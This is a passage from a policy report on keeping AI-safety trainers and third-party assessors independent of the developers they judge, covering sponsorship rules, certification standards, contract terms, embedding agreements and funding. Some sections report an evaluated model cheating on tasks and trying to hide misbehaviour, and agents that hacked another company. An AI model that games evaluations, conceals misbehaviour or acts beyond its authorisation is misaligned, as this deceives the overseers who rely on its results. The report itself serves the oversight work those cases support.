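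Companies may still sponsor courses, but a written agreement must be in place first, the provider must decide how to spend the money, and learners must know who gave it. The money can pay speakers or lower the price for all learners, but it cannot cover the travel or personal expenses of individual learners. Speakers may not sell their own products or services during the course, and no marketing is allowed in the room for 30 minutes before and after it. The provider also needs each learner's explicit consent before giving their name or contact details to an ineligible company.

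Some of these rules would suit AI-safety training poorly. A fellowship that uses a developer's money to pay its students' living costs would break the rule on personal expenses, yet without that money some good students could not take part. The exception for research methods would also be much too wide. A medical lecture on how to run a trial can avoid mentioning any particular drug, but much of AI-safety training is about methods, and some of these are the developers' own, such as their ways of testing safeguards. The definition of an ineligible company would also need rewriting, because ACCME lists software developers among the organisations it may accredit.

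### What sponsorship does to doctors

Drug companies pay for a lot of medical teaching. Klaus Lieb, speaking for the German Medical Association's drug commission, put their share at about 33% of accredited courses worldwide, according to the report of the *Cologne Consensus Conference* in 2015. So researchers have had many chances to study the effects of this funding, but the evidence is weaker than the strict rules might suggest.

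The 2017 systematic review *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* found only two studies of sponsored courses. One tracked prescriptions of two drugs before and after a drug company paid for doctors to attend seminars at resorts. Prescriptions of both drugs rose significantly within a few months. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they would have risen anyway, and any effect may have come partly from the free resort stay rather than the teaching.

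The other study was apparently Lieb and Scheurich (2014), *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*. They sent questionnaires to 1,388 doctors and matched the 160 replies with a year of prescribing records. Generic drugs made up 83% of prescriptions by doctors who never went to sponsored courses and 76% of those by the other doctors. The review rated the study's risk of bias as high. Doctors who refuse sponsored teaching are probably already warier of drug companies, so the courses may not have caused the difference.

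*Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, a German guideline, cites older research in which prescriptions of the sponsor's drug were 5.5% to 18.7% higher after sponsored courses. A 2017 review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, graded the evidence on sponsored courses as moderate. The results all point the same way, which is some reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not establish the size of the effect.

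These studies also measured what doctors prescribed, not what teachers said. Differences in prescribing could have come from slanted content, gratitude, or the kind of doctor who attends. For AI training, the closest equivalents would be which tools graduates use, which auditors they hire and which developers they join. A provider could collect this data, though it would take years to become informative.

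Hirers should not take good student reviews as a sign that a course is balanced, because learners may favor courses with industry support. In a survey reported in *Chinese physician perceptions regarding industry support of continuing medical education programs*, 84 of 123 respondents preferred such courses and only 6 preferred courses without industry support.

The best argument for letting companies teach is that they know things other people don't. *Framework for industry engagement and quality principles for industry-provided medical education* argues that medical knowledge dates quickly and that the drug industry employs many experts who could help. Griebenow (2017), in *Industry - from sponsor to provider?*, replied on behalf of a European accreditor's advisory committee that accreditors already accept company money, as long as the sponsor has no influence over topics, content, speakers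 or format. He asked why they should go further. The industry's argument is stronger in AI, where only the developers have some of the knowledge. But a course can bring in a developer's expert for a session without letting the developer decide what the course covers.

### When one organisation teaches and examines

A provider that also certifies its students has another conflict. It can attract more of them if they expect to pass, and a high failure rate would make its own teaching look bad. The international standard for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17024, deals with this directly. The third edition, from ISO (2026), treats teaching and certifying within one organisation, or within two related ones, as a threat to impartiality. It does not forbid the combination, but a certifying body in this position must:

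- identify the threats continually, and document how it removes or minimises them
- show that its certification work is independent of its teaching
- avoid giving the impression that taking both services brings any advantage
- accept equivalent training from elsewhere, if it exists, instead of insisting on its own
- keep trainers from examining or supervising their own students, unless it can show how it controls the conflict.

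The last rule was stricter in the 2012 edition, which normally required trainers to wait two years before examining people they had taught. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, slides from an accreditation company, describes the new approach as "evidence-based, not rule-based". This helps small fields, where the only competent examiner may also be the best teacher. But it also depends more on the certifying body's own diligence, and *Technical Note for AC474* (2026), from the American accreditor IAS, reports that certifying bodies do not always keep checking for threats to impartiality.

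Certifying bodies accredited by IAS have until March 2029 to move to the new edition of the standard (IAS, 2026), so for now a hirer should ask which edition applies. Many AI courses fall outside both editions, because the standard covers organisations that certify people's competence. A provider that only issues certificates of completion does not need to follow it.

BABL AI does not mention accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 on its programme page, so the standard is a benchmark here, not a rule that the firm has broken. Under that standard, the firm would need to explain two things. It requires all five of its own courses for full certification, which would be a problem if another provider offered equivalent training. It also names Brown as the instructor on the page but does not say who marks the exam.

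It is also unclear who else should offer certification. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly supported certification for the people who do this work, but disagreed about who was best placed to offer it.

### A procedure for hiring a trainer

An organisation that hires a trainer can combine the medical rules with the standard on examining. Neither appears to have been tested on AI-safety courses, so the steps below are reasonable but unproven precautions.

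1. **Collect declarations before anyone plans the course.** Everyone who chooses topics, readings, tools or speakers should fill in the kind of form described earlier for assessors, covering at least the past 24 months. The provider should add its sponsors, the products and audits it sells, and any fees it gets for referring students to employers. The period and the range of people come from ACCME.
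2. **Limit what people with ties can control.** A developer's current employees and owners should not plan the course or teach students how to judge that developer. They can explain how a tool or a system works. This is ACCME's exception for medical devices, and it replaces the exception for research methods, which is too wide for AI.
3. **Have outsiders review the syllabus.** Two reviewers with no ties to the provider or its sponsors should read the full materials before teaching starts, and at least one should prefer a different method from the trainer's. They should count how many examples, tools and readings come from each developer, then list what is missing. ACCME requires balanced content, but the counting and the choice of a sceptical reviewer are new suggestions.
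4. **Separate teaching from examining.** Someone who did not teach the students should set the pass mark and grade the answers, without seeing names. This goes a little further than ISO/IEC 17024, but it costs little for a written exam.
5. **Tell learners about the remaining ties.** They should get the notice before they enrol, while they can still choose another course. It should say what the hirer did about each tie, which a learner can judge, instead of declaring that every conflict has gone.
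6. **Control recruitment.** The provider should not pass on names, contact details or grades without each student's consent, and should keep job talks out of class time. ACCME's consent rule was written to stop marketing, and stretching it to cover hiring is the least tested step here.

The syllabus review is the step most worth paying for, because the other steps examine people and money, and a trainer with no financial ties can still teach a one-sided course. Reviewers can be biased too, so the hirer should keep their comments and the trainer's replies.

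### An invented course

Suppose a public agency wants to teach 30 of its staff to judge developers' safety reports. A provider offers a five-day course for $90,000, and a private developer has offered to pay $30,000 of that. The lead trainer left the developer 14 months ago and still owns shares in it. One of the developer's employees would teach a session on its testing tool. Eight of the 12 case studies concern the developer's models, and the lead trainer would mark the exam. The developer would also like to host a lunch and receive the attendee list.

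The agency should turn down the sponsorship because its staff will have to judge this developer's reports, even though the medical rules would allow it, since it lowers the price for everyone. If the agency has only $60,000 of its own, it could buy just over three days at the same daily price, which would probably be worth more than five days partly paid for by the developer.

The lead trainer counts as an owner under ACCME's rules, so they cannot plan the course. They could still teach the session on statistics, as long as it does not use the developer's results. Selling the shares would lift the exclusion, but the trainer would still have to declare the old job for another ten months and the shares for 24 months after the sale. The developer's employee can demonstrate the tool, but someone else should discuss whether the agency ought to use it.

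The reviewers should ask why two-thirds of the case studies come from one developer. There may be an innocent reason, such as the developer publishing more than its rivals, so the shares need not be equal. Replacing four of its eight case studies with ones from other developers would reduce its share to a third. At least one of its remaining case studies should examine a problem that the developer's own report missed. If each of the two reviewers needs two days at $1,000 a day, the review costs $4,000, or about 4% of the full price.

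An examiner from outside the teaching team marks the exam. The developer gets no list and no lunch. If it wants to recruit, it can hold an event on another day, and any of the agency's staff who begin talks about a job there must stop working on its reports. The agency then sends its staff a notice before they sign up:

> Your statistics trainer worked for the developer until 14 months ago and owns shares in it. The trainer did not choose the syllabus and will not mark your exam. One of the developer's employees will show you how its testing tool works, but will not advise you on whether to use it. The developer offered to pay part of the cost, and we declined.

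## Writing contract terms that protect the assessor's judgement

An assessor can pass every check on money, shares and jobs and still sign a contract that gives the developer control over the findings. If the developer chooses the questions, limits the evidence or can block the report, it can shape what the public learns even when the assessor is honest.

METR (2026) published the terms of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

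A developer's right to block reports can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose assessors complete 20 assessments and find serious problems in eight. If developers block four of those eight reports, the apparent rate of serious problems is 25% (4 of 16) instead of 40% (8 of 20).

### Weak and strong versions of each term

The model clauses below show how small changes in wording shift control between the parties. The 20-working-day limit comes from AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, and the other time limits are suggestions.

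| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer will specify the systems and questions to assess. | The parties agree on the subject in advance. The assessor may follow any lead that bears on it and report any question it could not pursue. |
| Method | The assessor will use tests that the developer has approved. | The developer may comment on the tests. The assessor chooses them and decides how to count the results. |
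| Depth of access | The developer will provide the access it considers appropriate. | The assessor gets the same access as the developer's own safety staff, except for items listed in an annex. |
| Length of access | Access ends when the developer releases the model. | Access lasts at least 20 working days, starting when everything works. The developer makes up any lost days. |
| Team | The developer may reject any member of the team. | The developer may object only on security or legal grounds, and in writing. |
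| Publication | The assessor may publish with the developer's consent. | The assessor may publish its conclusions, and the terms of this contract, without consent. |
| Redaction | The developer may remove confidential information. | The developer may remove only the kinds of information listed in an annex. The report marks each cut, and the assessor may say how it affects the conclusions. |
| Delay | The assessor may publish once the developer has finished its review. | The developer has 14 days to review the report. It may have 30 more if it needs them to fix a dangerous flaw. |
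| Termination | Either side may end the work at any time, in confidence. | Either side may end the work by giving written reasons. The assessor may publish that fact and its findings so far. |
| Renewal | The developer will consider further work after it has read the report. | The parties decide on further work before the developer sees any findings. |
| Staff | Employees may speak to the assessor if the developer approves. | Any employee may speak privately to the assessor about the subject of the assessment. The developer will not punish anyone for doing so in good faith. |

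Few assessors have the bargaining power to win all of these terms. Kokotajlo told NPR that changing this would take a legal mandate for outside evaluations. A small assessor should probably push hardest for the right to publish the terms, because readers can then take the weak ones into account. It is also hard for a developer to argue that this right would expose a trade secret. A vetter should ask to see the contract itself. If an assessor cannot say whether the developer was able to block its report, it is safest to assume that the developer could.

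### The embedding agreements of late 2026

Embedded assessors work inside a developer with access meant to resemble an employee's. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised such access. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

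The fullest accounts concern METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's own summary of its work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

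| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks | OpenAI approves a list of staff in advance and must be involved before others have substantive conversations |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
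| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can say publicly that they go too far, without revealing what they hide | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Delay | Reuters reports no right to delay | OpenAI can request one |
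| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over the reports as a whole, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |

METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger, but Anthropic's other assessors have weaker ones. Reuters describes three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report from August, is in this tier. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access. A vetter therefore has to ask whether an "independent evaluator at Anthropic" needs the company's approval to publish.

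OpenAI's agreements with its three other assessors also vary widely. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publicly share results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

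Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and the role creates a self-review threat because Goodfire could later assess a model it had helped to fix. Mowshowitz also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire should still declare the approach, since a refusal does not rule out a better offer later.

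Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Critics also say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI-safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list.

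Anthropic says that its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations, according to Clubic. METR takes no payment for this work. But Anthropic pays the assessors from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly, as CNBC (2026) reported, because it considers the work urgent and there is no settled way to fund it. Accenture may well meet Anthropic's condition, since it is so large that it hardly depends on these fees, but its sales partnership with Anthropic is still a conflict.

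### Choosing the questions and the method

An assessor's choice of method can greatly change the result, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust.

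A developer that controlled the method could have published only the figure it preferred, perhaps 11 hours to look safe or 270 hours to impress customers. METR could publish all three figures and explain the problem.

An assessor can keep control over the method, which AEF-1 covers under "analytic autonomy", and still listen to the developer. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full capabilities, while SecureBio kept control of how it tested them. This division is sensible because an evaluator who doesn't know how to bring out those capabilities may underestimate the danger.

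OpenAI accepts much of this in its own guidance. It describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, May 2026) recommends ways to design evaluations that give valid results. But good test design cannot make up for weak publication rights. A month later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own methods, and OpenAI could still have blocked METR from publishing some of its conclusions.

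An assessor can also have full control over its method but very little over its scope. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. If the worst problems arose in a different run, METR could do excellent work and still miss them. The report should therefore record who picked the run and what METR had asked for.

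### Time and depth of access

Too little time forces an assessor to take shortcuts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated with a team of three. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team first had two days on site and eventually six. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

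Mother Jones is a critical source with its own conflict of interest, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses. But the investigators themselves reported the heavy reliance on AI agents.

SecureBio had one day fewer than agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model, and it also reduced the scope of the assessment. If a contract sets only an end date, any delay comes entirely out of the assessor's testing time, so the testing period should start when the model, the data and the accounts all work.

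METR proposed in October 2026 that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Developers have a legitimate reason to resist this, because assessors also work with their competitors. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for this reason, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This is a reasonable compromise if the assessor can publish that Anthropic refused a request.

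### Redaction, delay and veto

Some redaction is necessary. A full account of how a model bypassed its safeguards could help criminals, and METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. But a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

A good way to handle redactions is to let the assessor read the uncut version and comment on the cuts, so that someone independent has checked the text readers can't see. METR (2025) did this when it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, and found that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance.

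A clause that lets the assessor comment on redactions does not cover evidence the developer never put in the report. METR (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on in the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. But that part relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A strong redaction clause should therefore also let the assessor comment on omissions.

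Apollo's terms on employee interviews are the most worrying in the OpenAI agreements. OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging statements employees make, and there may be no documents to prove them independently. Requiring confirmation is still defensible, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers should learn something from the refusal.

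Delaying publication can have much the same effect as vetoing it. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a three-month delay uses up half the time in which a finding about that model matters. A short extension of the review period is sensible when publication would expose a flaw the developer is still fixing, but an open-ended one is not.

These terms are negotiable. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The timing does not prove that the proposal changed the deal, but smaller assessors can cite published terms in their own negotiations.

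### Exit and renewal

METR has been unusually frank about how the wish to be invited back affected its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone knowing. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw from the assessment without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

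METR says it offered this silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim it cannot defend is good practice. Omitting the comparisons is a greater loss, since a reader might well want to know which company was the most careless.

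METR stands by its conclusions, and all four companies stayed to the end. If one had left, readers might have seen a report on three companies without learning that a fourth had dropped out. Announcing the participants at the start would be a simple remedy.

Several agreements could also lead to better access later. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions. METR's second assessment at OpenAI still depends on agreement about its scope. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

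Starting small to build trust makes sense, but in each case the assessor writes its first findings while the developer is still deciding how much to offer next. In the earlier model of incentives, this raises *d*, the effect of a softer report on the chance of keeping the client. If both sides agree on the next stage before the developer sees any findings, *d* falls to nearly zero for that stage.

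### What embedding gains and what it risks

The best argument for embedding assessors is that they cannot answer some questions from outside. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and learned from OpenAI that the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse ones. If a later model behaved better, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out which takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

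Embedded assessors risk growing too close to the developer's staff, since they may share an office with them for months. Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect, and those examiners have a mixed record.

In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, led an internal review of how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. The review found that the New York Fed's staff were too deferential to the banks, and one person interviewed had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra claimed this was for refusing to soften a finding that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied it, and a court later dismissed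 Segarra's lawsuit. Beim's review is good evidence that deference can become common even among officials with legal powers, though neither case shows how often examiners go easy on banks. METR has no legal powers and works at Anthropic by invitation.

Embedded teams may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he is hardly neutral, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty with far less material.

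The contract can reduce the familiarity threat by requiring the team to rotate and giving the final say on the conclusions to a reviewer who does not work in the developer's office. Secrecy rules could hinder that review. METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This limits leaks but also keeps those colleagues from questioning the team's judgement. A strong contract would clear at least one outside reviewer to see everything the team sees.

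### Protecting staff who speak to assessors

An assessor with full access to documents may still need employees to explain where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave this reason only verbally and without details of what was said or when. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job, and believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's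 commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told the reason was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. All three researchers warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had mentioned in their letter to its leaders. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

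OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But the effect on other staff does not depend on which one is. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This claim is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but at least some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful.

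OpenAI's use of an approved list in November helps the employees on it, because they know they may talk to the assessors. It does much less for an employee who has seen something alarming but is not on the list. If that person approaches Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which a frightened employee would want to avoid.

A better clause would state what employees may share and treat anything within those limits as authorised. Assessors are bound by secrecy agreements, so telling them something is not the same as leaking it to a competitor. The developer should still be able to punish someone who copies trade secrets for private use. If it accuses an employee of telling an assessor too much, it should give that person the details in writing and let someone outside the management chain review the decision. It should also tell the assessor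 about the accusation, because the assessor may have records of what the employee said.

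## Other ways to pay assessors

Good contract terms make it harder for a developer to punish an honest assessor. They work better if the developer doesn't control the assessor's income, and several proposals would remove that control.

### Where the money comes from now

The non-profit METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, 99.7% of its revenue, and nothing for services, according to the summary of its tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at the same rate. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, CNBC reports. That is more than eight times its 2024 spending, though METR has grown since then and the commitments are not yet cash.

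SecureBio and Apollo Research, as described earlier, take money from developers, though SecureBio does so only for its costs.

A third group relies on investors as well as customers. Krishnan (2026), who runs the evaluation company Vals AI, announced in *Series A* that it had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vals AI tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals. Its users include both AI developers and the companies that buy their models, according to *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* by 8VC, another investor. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to developers, and its sales were running at more than $30 million a year by December 2025.

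Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both firms and in OpenAI, so it can profit from a developer's success and from the companies that grade that developer. Both firms mostly measure how useful models are, which makes the conflict less serious, but Vals AI is moving into safety. In August it released an index of AI's ability to improve itself, made with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to developers. A vetter should ask who chose the tests in that index.

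The largest sum on record is in Anthropic's deal with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, although some of it may go to staff training and tools instead of assessments.

### Choosing the assessor and paying the bill

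A developer can fund an audit without picking the auditor, for example by paying a compulsory fee to a regulator that picks one. It can also pick an assessor without paying, as Anthropic did with METR. Reuters found that experts worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, a concern that applies even when the reviewers are unpaid.

Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. Whoever chooses decides which assessors get repeat work, and the hope of repeat work had the largest effect in the earlier model of incentives. An auditor assigned by a regulator has little reason to please the developer, even if the fee ultimately comes from the developer. No experiment has separated the two effects, since the researchers in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

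Developers may cooperate less when they can't choose their assessors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A developer may also share more with an assessor it trusts. A regulator that assigns assessors would therefore need the power to demand evidence, because it could not rely on developers' goodwill.

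| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the fee | Who can end the relationship | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Donors decide whom to support, but the developer decides whom to let in | Donors, through the size of the grant | Donors or the developer | Donors may own shares in developers, or prefer alarming results |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | The managers, or the developers if they stop contributing | Assessors may want to please the developers as a group |
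| A regulator, from a levy | The regulator, possibly by lot | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator may not want to hear about problems it missed |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer and the assessor | The insurer, or the developer if it changes insurer | The insurer wants to sell policies, and loses only what it has insured |
| Taxpayers, for a public evaluator | The government | The government, through its budget | The government | Ministers may want the country's own developers to succeed |

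### Donors

Assessors funded by charity need not fear losing a fee, but donors can have interests too. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not mention investors. METR lists among its funding grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

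A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring findings. But many people give to AI-safety organisations because they fear a catastrophe, and a frightening report may persuade them to give more. A vetter should therefore look for pressure both to reassure and to alarm. It helps if an evaluator has many donors with different views and receives its grants several years in advance.

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR has since shown that a well-known evaluator can raise a lot of money, but the jump in its fundraising from $13.6 million in a year to $71 million in six months is also a sign of unpredictability. Donations could fall just as fast if public attention moved elsewhere, and little-known evaluators may never have benefited from the increase.

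Donor funding also does not give assessors access to evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's autumn study of Anthropic found that AI development there, measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. METR took no payment for the study, yet readers could not check its main result.

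Changing who pays assessors does not remove their personal ties. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. METR would have to manage that tie however it was funded.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the top companies, that spending is $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this amount to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

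The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money for a shared fund. An independent non-profit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement is partly meant to reduce the risk under competition law, since regulators may scrutinise rivals that pool resources. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

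The proposal breaks the direct link between an assessor and the company it assesses, but developers could still jointly put pressure on the fund. If six developers contributed equally and two threatened to leave after harsh reports, the fund would risk losing a third of its income. Its managers might start to favour assessors acceptable to every contributor, without anyone telling them to. Contracts that commit each developer for five years, with no exit after a bad report, would reduce this danger, as would a board on which the contributors had no majority.

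Anthropic said in September 2026 that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework the company issued in June. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should both contribute to a pooled fund. Having both sources would make it harder for developers to leave the fund short of money.

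Anthropic's statement is useful because a company that benefits from choosing its own assessors has said the arrangement should not last. But the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to an amount or a date, and Anthropic meanwhile pays Accenture directly. As of December 2026, no pooled fund for assessing the leading developers appears to have started work.

A single fund would also concentrate power. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. If one fund chose every assessor and favoured a flawed method, all the assessments could miss the same problem. The fund could avoid this by reserving part of its money for assessors who use a different method.

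### A levy run by a regulator

A levy is a pooled fund that developers must pay into. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American listed companies have paid a levy to fund the board that oversees their auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. A levy on AI developers could also fund the audits themselves.

Trout (2024) proposes something close to this as part of a government insurance programme. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for every training run above a certain size. The main measure would be effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. Independent experts would work on the risk models and on safety research. Because the fee would rise with the estimated risk, developers would have a strong reason to argue with these experts, so developers should have no say in appointing them.

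The simpler levy below uses invented developers and borrows Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%.

| Developers | AI capital spending, each | Levy, each | Levy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| Two medium | $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| Two small | $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| All six | | | $170 million |

Suppose the regulator spends 10% of this ($17 million) on administration and 20% ($34 million) on having other assessors repeat a sample of the tests. That leaves $119 million. If each developer needs one audit a year at a fixed price of $15 million, the six audits cost $90 million, and the regulator has $29 million left for investigating incidents.

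For each audit, the regulator excludes assessors with disqualifying ties and picks one at random from the rest of its approved list. The assessor keeps the job for three years. The developer can object only by identifying a conflict the regulator missed. A lenient report barely improves the assessor's chance of future work, because the next draw is also random.

Several weaknesses show up in the numbers:

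- **Staff.** If an assessor costs $500,000 a year including overheads, each audit pays for 30 people, and the six need 180. CNBC puts METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50. The levy could easily raise money faster than the field can find qualified people, so it should probably start smaller and spend some of its income on training.
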